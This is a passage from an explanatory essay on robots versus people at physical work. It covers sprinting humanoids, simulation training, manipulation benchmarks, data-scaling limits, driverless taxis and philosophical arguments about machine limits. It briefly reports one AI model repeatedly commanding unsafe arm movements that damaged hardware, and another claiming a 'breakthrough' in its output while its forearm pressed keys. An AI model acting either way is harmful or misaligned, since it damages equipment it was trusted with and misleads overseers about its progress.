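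The rest is control, which engineers now develop largely in simulation. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for another sprinter, a 1.8-metre humanoid from Noetix Robotics. The team simulated about 33,000 copies of the robot at once. Fifty times a second, a neural network read each copy's joint positions and body rotation and set targets for its 17 joints. The network received a reward at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusted the network to increase that reward. Most of the reward was for running at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction, with penalties for wasting energy or straining the joints. The rest was for moving like a person, measured against 268 seconds of recorded human motion. The simulator also varied friction, mass and motor behaviour so that the network couldn't rely on one exact version of the physics. Training took about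 15 hours.

The team then copied the network to the real robot without further training, and a lighter version of the machine ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. That is slower than Tiangong and much slower than Bolt, but faster than many people.

Choosing the right reward took some insight. Engineers usually teach a robot to turn by rewarding it for rotating its body at the commanded rate. Above about 4 metres a second, each footfall twists the body from side to side, so its rotation at any instant is a poor guide to where the robot is heading. With the usual reward, the simulated robot was told to run in a circle with a radius of 19 metres but ran in one of 147 metres. When Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead, the radius fell to 24 metres, and the robot learned by itself to lean into the bend.

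Better control can't push a robot past the limits of its motors. At top speed, the Noetix robot's hips and knees used about 99% of their available torque (turning force). *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four-legged robots, whose top speed rises roughly in line with their motor power.

### What the records leave out

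Tiangong could run faster still with a better start. In its first run to beat Bolt's time, it stood upright at the line and waited almost a second before moving, apparently because it had missed the signal. Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist, estimated for Rediff's report that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before the robot.

Stopping is a more serious weakness. After its 8.86-second run, Tiangong hit a padded barrier and fell, with sparks flying from its waist, according to the Associated Press (2026). The run wouldn't have counted under the rules for Cassie's 2022 record, which required the robot to begin and end standing still, without a fall. When Cassie's designers first had it switch from running to standing as soon as they gave the signal, it fell more than nine times in ten. They got it to stop reliably only by delaying the switch until one foot was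 at its highest point and by commanding a slight backward speed.

The high jumps aren't directly comparable either. Tiangong cleared 2.88 metres from a standing start, while Javier Sotomayor set the human record of 2.45 metres with a run-up. A run-up helps people jump higher, so this difference doesn't favour the robot. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots competed in their own categories and conditions, so none of their marks officially replaces a human record.

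These weaknesses resemble the ones that roboticists identified before the records fell. In April 2024 *Science Robotics* published *Why animals can outrun robots*, a review by Samuel Burden of the University of Washington and four colleagues. It compared animals and machines on five systems that running needs: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. The engineered parts were mostly as good or better. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, can deliver up to 10 kilowatts per kilogram, about ten times as much as animal tissue, according to CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet)* (2024). The review concluded that animals ran better because their parts worked together better. A muscle, for instance, makes its own power and contains its own sensors, while a robot needs separate components for each.

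There were exceptions. Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, noted that an animal's metabolism gives it nearly a hundred times the range that a battery gives a robot, though the advantage disappears if the robot can recharge on the way. He also wrote that the attempt to measure how well whole machines run was unfinished, because nobody had good measures of agility or robustness.

In 2024 people could still outrun robots, but at the 2026 races no one could keep up with the best robot on a track. The change fits the review's diagnosis of poor integration fairly well, since X-Humanoid won with familiar kinds of motors and batteries in a lighter and better-matched body. But its motors also improved, so better integration doesn't explain the whole gain.

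But the review judged runners by agility, range and robustness, and a sprint down a flat lane tests very little of these. Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026) gives some evidence of robustness, reporting that a Tiangong robot in the 400 metres tripped over a fallen rival, kept its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds. However, Huang and colleagues' simulated robot recovered from every sudden shove at 5.5 metres a second, but from only 56% of backward shoves at 6.5, because its motors had almost no strength to spare. Many animals are also still faster than robots, and a cheetah can run more than twice as fast as Tiangong.

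### Is the human range narrow?

These histories bear on a well-known argument that machines will pass people quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made an influential case for it in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He replaced the usual picture of intelligence, a line from the village idiot to Einstein, with a longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit close together near one end, because the brains of the last two have almost the same design. If he is right, an AI that reaches the level of the village idiot should pass Einstein soon afterwards.

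Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejected the last step. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) uses the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some fast and others barely moving. The slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank, and a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon. But someone building a car from scratch who has reached two miles an hour may need centuries to build a rocket car. Likewise, people may differ in ability mainly because harmful mutations have damaged a shared design to different degrees. An engineer who can match a damaged copy can't necessarily build an undamaged one, so the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how soon AI will get from one level of human ability to another.

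The game records supported Grace's view. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* found that machines took about 40 years to go from a respectable amateur's level to world class at checkers, and decades at chess and Go. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that poker programs took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable in one common version. Yudkowsky agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range.

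| Task | Machines enter the human range | Machines surpass the best people | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | 1997, already above average | 2015 | 18 |
| Labelling photographs (the ImageNet test) | 2013 | 2017 | 4 |
| 100-metre sprint | between 2022 and 2025 | 2026 | 1 to 4 |

For the photographs, a program "enters the range" when it makes about twice as many errors as a person, and the last date is when a program made half as many as a person.

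The last two rows suggest that the crossing isn't always slow, even at tasks where human ability varies widely. AI Impacts used running as an example of wide variation because the fastest sprinters run 100 metres in about half the time of mediocre ones, which makes a mediocre time about 19 seconds. Cassie was slower than that in 2022, and four years later Tiangong was faster than Bolt.

The years a machine needs to cross a range of human skill depend on the range's width and on how fast machines are improving at the time. The similarity of human brains and the spread of human scores don't determine that speed. In running, it depended partly on effort, as the number of teams at the Games more than doubled in a year, to 666. In chess, it depended on hardware, and each doubling added few Elo points. Grace roughly estimated that a human brain would gain about 300 Elo points if it doubled in size.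 A program that gained as much from each doubling of hardware would cover the 2,100 points between a beginner and a champion in seven doublings, or about ten years instead of 49. Grace called the steps behind this estimate problematic, but it illustrates how a different kind of AI could cross the same range much sooner.

The game histories may also measure the wrong range for testing Yudkowsky's argument, which was about people whose brains differ. A chess beginner and a champion differ mostly in practice. A fair test would compare the least and most gifted players after years of equal training, and the gap between them is probably much smaller. So the decades in the table don't refute the claim that differences in natural talent are small. They do show that a machine can take a long time to get from an untrained person's level to a master's, and those are the levels that matter for whether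 it can do a job.

### Why these tasks fell first

Chess, Go, theorem proving and sprinting have a clear score. The player wins or loses, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and a clock gives the runner's time. These scores show immediately whether a change to a program improved it.

Machines can also practice a great deal. AlphaGo's successor could play itself as often as its designers wanted, and the Noetix robot's 33,000 simulated copies could fall over without breaking anything. By Moravec's account, real-world robots needed experience from a large industry that never grew as he expected. Simulation can supply much of that experience for running, because the physics of a foot hitting a hard track is fairly easy to model.

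Finally, the conditions of the task hardly change. A chessboard always has 64 squares, and a running lane is flat and empty. Huang and colleagues trained their robot only on mild terrain and say that it would need to sense the ground ahead to handle stairs. The robot receives no camera images, and it can manage without them on a track but not in a crowded street.

Success at such tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks without these features. When a robot tidies a stranger's kitchen, a good result is hard to define, breakages cost money, and the next kitchen will be different. China's official newspaper, People's Daily, wrote during the Games that housekeeping and caregiving robots were still "in the pilot and validation phase", the Associated Press reported. Organisers also choose contests that they can score, so few of the tasks at which machines have famously beaten people are hard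 to score.

Engineers can sometimes build the test or the place to practise that a task lacks. Mathematicians could take years to check a long proof by reading it. Lean lets a computer do the checking, so a program can test its own attempts at proofs without waiting for a human reader. Anyone who cites such cases to predict that machines will soon overtake nurses or plumbers would have to show that engineers can build a comparable test and place to practise for those jobs.

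## How close are robots to people at physical work?

Most physical jobs, from plumbing to nursing, depend on manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects, usually with hands or grippers. Robots now outrun people on a track, but they are far behind people at manipulation. In 2026 a robot can often do a handling task it has practised nearly every time, but it usually fails at a new task in an unfamiliar room.

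### Why handling objects is hard

The sprinting robots learned to run mostly in simulation. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), by Ken Goldberg, explains why simulation works badly for teaching robots to use their hands. Goldberg is a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. When a gripper picks something up, the points of contact keep shifting, both surfaces bend slightly, and the friction between them depends on microscopic roughness. Nobody can measure these effects accurately enough to simulate them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

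People cope with these problems largely by touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She still lights the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in her muscles and the rest of her hand. The films are therefore better evidence that fingertip touch makes people quick and reliable than that it is essential.

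Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

Soft objects add to the difficulty because a towel can bunch up in countless ways, while a wooden block can rest on only six sides. Mistakes are also often permanent. A robot that knocks a cup off a table usually can't get it back, whereas a chess program can start another game.

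### Two ways to control an arm

Most companies that build general-purpose robots train a policy, a program that turns the latest sensor readings into the next movement. Someone steers the robot by remote control through the same short task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. A neural network then learns to imitate the recorded movements. In vision-language-action models, the network learns from text and pictures before it trains on robot data. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that such a network has already learned what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it.

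Researchers can also skip the robot training and connect a general-purpose AI model, of the kind that runs chatbots, to a robot arm. The model uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go next, how to turn it and how far to open it. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles and moves the arm, and then the model repeats the process with new images.

### General models on a real robot

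In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first systematic comparison of many general models on a physical robot. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

The team gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control of a two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist and another overhead. Some models ran at several settings, such as more reasoning or faster service, for a total of 15 configurations. Each configuration tried each of six tasks 20 times: stacking bowls, putting three objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. A trial ended when the model stopped, when the hardware failed or after 40 actions.

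Scores counted partial progress. In the safe task, each object placed inside earned 25%, and closing the lid with all three inside earned the last 25%. A model kept its best score from a trial even if it later undid the work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that also competed, graded every trial from the camera footage. That could have biased the scores in its favour, though it didn't come top.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. The strongest models scored 45% to 48% mostly by partly completing many tasks, and they finished relatively few.

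Much of the difference between strong and weak models came from grasping. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of attempts, while three of the stronger models missed 32% to 39% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time but spent an average of 6.7 of its 40 actions positioning the gripper.

The bowl task shows what a robot loses without a good sense of touch. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so it had to pinch the side wall. A person would have felt the bowl, but the wall was so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The five stronger models learned to check by lifting the gripper and looking, and they finished the task in at least 70% of trials. The weaker models often let go of a bowl they already held and tried again, and they finished in at most 25%.

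When a stronger model scored badly, it had usually made a mistake it couldn't undo. Some knocked objects off the table or bumped the safe shut too early. In one trial, Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid on its curved side, and it shot out of reach.

Almost every model failed to stand bottles upright. In 180 trials, 20 per model, the robot stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two. This was partly because the bottles lay so far away that the arms were almost straight when they reached them, and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt. A person would probably have pulled the bottles closer first. Leet and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to find strategies that suit the limits of the robot's body.

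Speed and cost improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, completed 12.4 subtasks an hour at $2.36 each. By early September, the fastest configuration of Astra completed 54.4 an hour, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had cut the lowest cost to $0.38. But no model was both fast and cheap. The fastest Astra configuration cost $4.51 a subtask, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took more than four minutes on each one. Argon, the top scorer, completed only 7.1 an hour, and while reasoning it sometimes left the arms in a strained position for so long that one arm overheated. Even the fastest configuration averaged more than a minute for steps such as putting one object in a safe, which would take a person a few seconds.

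Astra does better with a looser time limit. Leet and colleagues cite a test in which it could also write its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, including assembly and towel folding, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also cite a team that stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 recorded trials because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

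### Why the score can't keep doubling

Leet and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the scores of configurations that set a new record on release between July and October 2026. The line implies that the best score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). The interval is lopsided because Argon's lead is so small that it set a record in only 45% of the samples when the team repeatedly resampled the trials. Without that record, the doubling time was around 42 days.

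A score can't exceed 100%, so this trend can't continue for long. Starting at 48.4% and doubling every 53.9 days, the score would reach 100% after 53.9 × log₂(100/48.4) ≈ 56 days.

A common way to model a capped score is to track its odds, the points won divided by the points lost. At 48.4% the odds are about 0.94. If the odds doubled every 53.9 days, the score would rise to 65%, 79%, 88% and 94% over about seven months. When a score is very low, doubling the odds and doubling the score give nearly the same curve, because almost all the points are still lost. Early doublings are therefore little help in predicting how the score will rise as it nears the cap.

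When a robot succeeds at nearly every attempt, its failure rate is more informative than its success rate. Going from 98% to 99% success halves the number of mistakes that someone has to fix. A perfect score on six tabletop tasks would mainly mean that researchers needed a harder test.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Every model in the bowl trials recognised that it had to pinch the side wall, but only the five stronger ones did so reliably. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap between knowing what to do and doing it by giving five models the same 40 computer tasks with and without a body. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as editing documents and changing settings, and covered ten applications. When the models could send clicks and keystrokes straight to the computer, they completed between 31 and 39 tasks each.

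Then each model had to steer a simulated robot that typed on a simulated keyboard and moved a simulated mouse. The keyboard and mouse were connected to a working desktop, so the same software checked for success both times. The robot had either one arm with a rigid probe or two arms with jointed hands.

| Model | Tasks completed with the probe (of 40) | Tasks completed with the hands (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
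| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 |

The most common failure was a key press that didn't register. A key had to travel two millimetres to register, and presses fell short in 27% to 32% of attempts by the two GPT models and 40% to 70% of attempts by the others. In failed presses with the probe, the tip was usually still in the air. Some models also failed to account for the rest of the robot. GLM-5.3-Flash's output claimed a "breakthrough" in controlling the arm while the robot's forearm lay on the keyboard, where it pressed keys 35 times.

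A more human body helps a robot only if its controller can manage it. Jointed hands let Astra hold down one key while pressing another, but Opus 5.5 hit wrong keys in 9% of attempts with the hands, compared with 3% with the probe.

A higher decision limit would not have closed the gap. Astra needed a median of 8 decisions for a task on screen and 33 with either body, and raising its limit from 80 decisions to 100 let it complete only two more tasks with each. The simulation also made the tasks easier by pausing the physics while a model was reasoning, so the robot never had to react quickly. On the other hand, none of the models had practised with these robots, so the result measures how well general knowledge transfers to an unfamiliar body. A policy trained to type might do much better.

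### What a hundred demonstrations can do

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot controllers outside the laboratory: five vision-language-action policies and three general models. For 41 days in September and October 2026, operators ran them in places such as homes, offices, factories and food courts, making up tasks with whatever objects were at hand. Two anonymous systems attempted each task under the same conditions. In 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category, from picking things up to using tools.

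The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

General models got slightly further than the policies, which gives Sutton's view some support. In 901 head-to-head contests, the general model made more progress in 394, the policy did in 265, and they tied in the rest. The advantage came from Opus 5.5 and Astra, while Grok 4.7 did worse than the policies it faced.

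The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues trained each policy on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded where the test would happen, and then ran 25 trials. Each robot had its own five tasks, and the table shows the average share of trials that ended in full success.

| Robot | Best policy | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% | 16.0% |
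| YAM, a two-armed robot | 93.6% | 20.0% |
| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | 0% | 0% |

π0.5, the best policy on the two-armed robot, used a dustpan successfully in all 25 trials. On the humanoid, neither it nor any other policy ever finished a task, although the tasks were ordinary chores such as folding a towel, hanging up keys and loading a washing machine. The tasks differed between robots, so the results don't isolate the effect of the robot's body. But the humanoid did poorly, and companies are promoting that type of robot as a replacement for human workers.

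Success also varied from task to task on the same robot. After training on the Franka arm, a policy called LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder. Another policy, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88% of trials.

The policy GR00T N1.7 stood a fallen bottle upright in 96% of trials, while the general models tested by Leet and colleagues almost never did. The robots and bottle positions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a policy trained on demonstrations of the task can copy a grasp that lets the bottle turn, whereas a general model has to find one itself.

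### Can a robot learn dexterity from film?

Collecting demonstrations by remote control is slow, so several companies train robots on video of people at work. In 2025 Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. Brooks argues that such video can't teach robots to use their hands skillfully.

He starts with the successes that people cite for learning from huge amounts of data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, engineers gave the network data in a form that already kept what a person would need. Speech recognition relies on signal processing that telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Image networks copy the structure of part of an animal's visual system. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Nobody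 has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Film of a hand doesn't record the forces, so a network that learns only from film lacks information that the person was using.

Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers "any time within decades". His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

A reader of Brooks's site raised the best objection in principle, that enough film might make up for the missing touch, much as text alone was enough to make language models fluent. Sceptics had long argued that a machine could never master language without access to the things words refer to. Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what jobs in factories or nursing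 require.

In September 2025, Holson published a challenge in IEEE Spectrum made up of 15 household tasks, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He wrote that each would require an advance on existing methods, and he expected the hardest to take robots a year or more. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which presented the tasks as an illustration of Moravec's paradox, had completed 11 of them with robots that had no force sensors. Images from a camera near the robot's fingers show the rubber on them and the object deforming, and the network can infer the force from that. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

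This counts against the idea that cameras can't be enough for such tasks. It doesn't settle the dispute about film of people, because the robots learned from hundreds of demonstrations by remote control. *Motus2* (2026) gives more direct evidence that such film helps. It reports 20 trials at each of five dexterous tasks, including screwing in a light bulb. All versions of the model received the same practice with the robot. A version without film of people failed every time, one that had first learned from first-person film succeeded 51% of the time, and one that also trained on other robot data reached 84%.

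### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg estimated the size of the shortage of robot data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large AI model. In August 2025, the largest set of remote-control robot demonstrations contained about one year of data, collected in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to match a chatbot's data. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg considered it unreliable for training because software can't recover exact finger movements from flat images.

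The estimate assumes that collection stays equally slow and that robots need as much data as chatbots. Collection has already sped up. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person film. Goldberg's 100,000 years come to about 880 million hours, so if an hour of film is as useful as an hour of robot data, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 880-fold in a year. But film doesn't record the motor commands a robot needs, so it is probably less useful.

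How much data robots need is harder to say. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives Dyna's scores on 14 tasks after some practice with a robot. They were 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% through 100,000 hours and reached 90% with a million. If that task is one of the 14 and all count equally, it accounts for more than six of the eight points gained between 100,000 hours and a million, and the other tasks hardly improved. That would count against Dyna's claim that performance rises without reaching plateaus.

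*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports a similar climb on tasks the robot had not practised. Success on one robot was 17.1% with 300 hours of data, 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. A straight line through the first and last figures adds 13.5 points for every tenfold increase in data and would reach 90% at about 75 million hours. A line through the last two figures is steeper and would reach 90% at about 4 million hours. These are crude extrapolations, but even 75 million hours is less than a tenth of Goldberg's 880 million. *EgoScale* (2026) reports steady gains in robot dexterity as film of people increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

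Some skills did not improve with more training data. The robots in *GE-Act 2.0* never managed to work a zip in 240 trials, however much training they had.

Precision is a particular obstacle. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that in tasks such as putting a peg in a hole, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, N. If the power is one half, for example, cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times as much data. The paper also reports that reaching a fixed success rate takes more demonstrations as the error the task allows, P, gets smaller. The logarithm of N rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where c is a constant.

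Suppose, for example, that the second pattern takes the form log₁₀ N = 2 + 2/(P − 1), with P in millimetres. A task that allows an error of 3 millimetres then takes 1,000 demonstrations, one that allows 2 takes 10,000, and one that allows 1.5 takes a million. At 1 millimetre, the value of c in this example, no amount of data is enough. If c depends on what a robot can sense, fingertip touch might lower it, and Brooks's objection would matter most there. But nobody has shown this, and a stiffer arm or a better camera might help as much.

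### Speed and reliability on the job

Some robots are now very reliable at jobs they have practised. Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026) describes a model trained on half a million hours of activity, recorded with devices that people wore. After about one hour of robot practice for each task, it averaged 99% success at packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, up from 64% for Generalist's previous model. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier robots, and could work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. Generalist reported these figures itself and compared its robots with other robots, not with experienced workers.

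Figure AI's robots nearly matched a human worker in the ten-hour parcel contest. At a 1% failure rate, they would have mishandled about 127 parcels, and someone would have had to find them. Some of Generalist's robots fail less often than that. One packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which implies with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 600 attempts. That assumes the run was typical, and a company can choose which runs to publish.

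Robots can also finish a task without doing it well. Dyna Robotics says that DYNA-2 and its predecessor both completed 99.9% of tasks in its real-world tests, but DYNA-2's work passed the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. At a customer's site where neither had trained, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46% of its predecessor's, but a laundry with that pass rate would still have to redo 13% of its work.

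Robots are also getting faster at learning new tasks, which affects whether people will keep a lead at new kinds of work. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success at short, simple movements after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after five minutes of data for each task. A robot that works 59% of the time isn't yet useful, but earlier robots needed hundreds of demonstrations to learn one task.

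### Robots in factories and homes

Industrial arms have worked in factories for about sixty years because engineers arrange everything around them so that each movement can be the same. Newer robots work where the objects vary but the place and the job stay much the same. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels over four years, according to Goldberg. They run by themselves, but they drop a parcel a few times an hour and need help from a human operator. They also collected 22 years of robot data, which Ambi used to teach them to stack parcels as well. This is a small version of what Moravec hoped for, in which working robots produce the experience that improves the next ones.

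Robots running Dyna's earlier model already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. Other companies avoid learned controllers because these controllers are hard to predict. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026), John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots clean floors and check store shelves, calls such controllers a "black box" that doesn't always behave the same way twice.

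Homes are much harder for robots than warehouses. Wai-keung Fung, in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (2026), argues that the real test for humanoids is the laundry. Robohub, a robotics news site, wrote in October 2026 that no robot system could reliably handle the whole laundry process, and that even folding remained a challenge. Generalist's robot folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, but it folded only one kind of garment, at a bench it had practised at. A household robot would also have to find the clothes, sort them, run the machine and put everything away. Holson warned in Scientific American that even the impressive household demonstrations might fail on a different table, in different light or with a different sock. Each step towards handling such variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

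Safety is another barrier for walking robots. A humanoid stays upright by putting a lot of energy into its legs, and when it falls, that energy can injure anyone nearby. Brooks points out that doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight and the energy it needs by at least as much. A full-size humanoid can therefore be dangerous even if a small one seems harmless, and he advises people to stay three metres from a full-size robot that is walking. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, which doesn't fall over when the power fails.

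Holson used to think that useful home robots were at least 15 years away. After the household challenge, he cut that estimate to at least six years. He still expects a long delay between a working demonstration and a product. He cites Waymo, which was testing driverless cars on public roads in 2009 but couldn't sell him a ride until 2024.

### Driverless taxis and their human helpers

Driving is a physical job that machines now do for paying customers in several American cities, with nobody at the wheel, but people still help. Goldberg explains that when a Waymo taxi meets an unfamiliar situation, a human operator logs in remotely and guides it. Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed to allow for such help. In 2018 it meant that a car would take its passengers anywhere with no further human control. By 2025 it meant that nobody sat in the driver's seat, although people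 monitored the cars from elsewhere and occasionally sent instructions. Tesla's robotaxis still carried a safety operator in the front passenger seat.

A driverless taxi's crash rate reflects both the car and its remote staff, on the streets and in the weather the company chooses to operate in. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets and count crashes of the same severity. Even if the taxis did much better than the human drivers, the cars alone might not, because nobody knows how they would have handled the situations where a person stepped in.

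Robotaxis rely on remote workers in situations the car can't handle, so people are still better at that part of driving. This matters more for the claim that robots will surpass people at everything than it does for cost. If one remote worker can look after 20 taxis, the company needs far fewer people than it would need drivers. As the cars improve, each worker should be able to look after more of them. The number of taxis per worker is a better measure of how much of the job machines have taken over than the number of taxis on the road.

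## Is any human task beyond machines in principle?

Driverless taxis still need remote helpers, and walking humanoids can't yet do the laundry, but better engineering might fix both problems. Anyone who thinks some tasks will always be beyond machines needs a reason that would hold however good the engineering became. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have offered several.

### The existence argument

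1. For every human task, there are people who do it.
2. People are physical systems, so they do these tasks through physical processes in their brains and bodies.
3. Whatever one physical system does, engineers could in principle build another to do.
4. Therefore, engineers could in principle build machines that do every human task.

The argument covers physical tasks as well as mental ones. A person who lights a match by touch proves that some arrangement of matter can do so, and no known law of physics requires that arrangement to be alive.

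As AI Impacts (2022) points out, one person's brain is not enough to show that a machine could do every human task, because nobody does everything that people do. A brain may hold only enough knowledge for one career, in which case a machine that could do any career would have to store much more and might cost much more. All human brains together do cover every task, so AI Impacts uses the whole population as its example. It counts the cost of a task as the labour of the person who does it, not the upkeep of the entire species. Because the population consists of billions of specialists, it is better evidence that many machines could together do every task than that one robot could.

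The weakest step is from "physically possible" to "engineers could build it". AI Impacts illustrates the gap with Niagara Falls. The water there was in some exact configuration ten minutes ago, so that configuration is possible, but nobody could ever arrange the water that way again. Tasks don't require such exact reproduction. A robot that folds a shirt doesn't have to copy any particular person's brain or hands, because many different machines could fold it equally well.

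Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show when or how machines could match people, or at what cost. The sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible, but engineers have been trying to build fusion power plants since the 1950s. The argument also doesn't show that machines could surpass people, because the fact that people can do something doesn't prove that anything could do it better.

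### Evolution and brain emulation

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two versions of the argument with more detail on how engineers might succeed. He defined "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine with no inner experience could qualify.

Chalmers's emulation argument starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. The second premise is that people will be able to emulate the brain within centuries. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour. An emulated brain would count as AI, so Chalmers concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it.

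His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

Emulating a brain wouldn't require anyone to understand intelligence, but making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it smarter than the original. The evolutionary argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Our existence can't settle that, because creatures can ask the question only on planets where evolution succeeded, however rare those are. Animals such as octopuses and crows provide better evidence, because they became good at solving problems on separate branches of the evolutionary tree. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the early steps toward human intelligence, but not for the last one.

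Someone could also reject both arguments by denying that people are purely physical. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence that anything non-physical affects the brain in ways no machine could copy. He didn't consider the matter entirely settled.

Chalmers doubted that programmers would achieve human-level AI by writing its program from scratch, but he did not rule out machine learning or artificial evolution. He noted that every approach had so far proved surprisingly hard, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040.

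### Hubert Dreyfus on bodily know-how

In 1972, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, most AI programs applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't work that way. An experienced driver changes gear by the feel and sound of the car and couldn't write down rules for when to do it. A programmer who tries to write such rules also needs rules for when each one applies, then rules for applying those, and so on without end. People avoid this problem, in his view, because they have bodies, habits and concerns that make some features of a situation stand out.

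If Dreyfus's objection is right, it rules out programs that follow explicit rules. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does. Engineers can build neural networks, so the objection applies to machines in general only if every machine has to follow explicit rules.

Robots have since provided good evidence that Dreyfus's criticism was right but does not limit what machines can do. The policy that could stand a fallen bottle upright had learned from demonstrations, and the Noetix sprinter learned on its own to lean into a bend. Neither followed a written rule for the skill.

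A defender of Dreyfus could answer that these are practised skills, and that the real test of know-how is an unfamiliar situation, which robots still handle badly. Perhaps a machine that has never been hungry or embarrassed can't tell what matters in a stranger's kitchen. But that is now a prediction about how far learning from experience will go, and the existence argument still applies to it. Whatever a human body contributes, an engineer could try to build a robot body that does the same.

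### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

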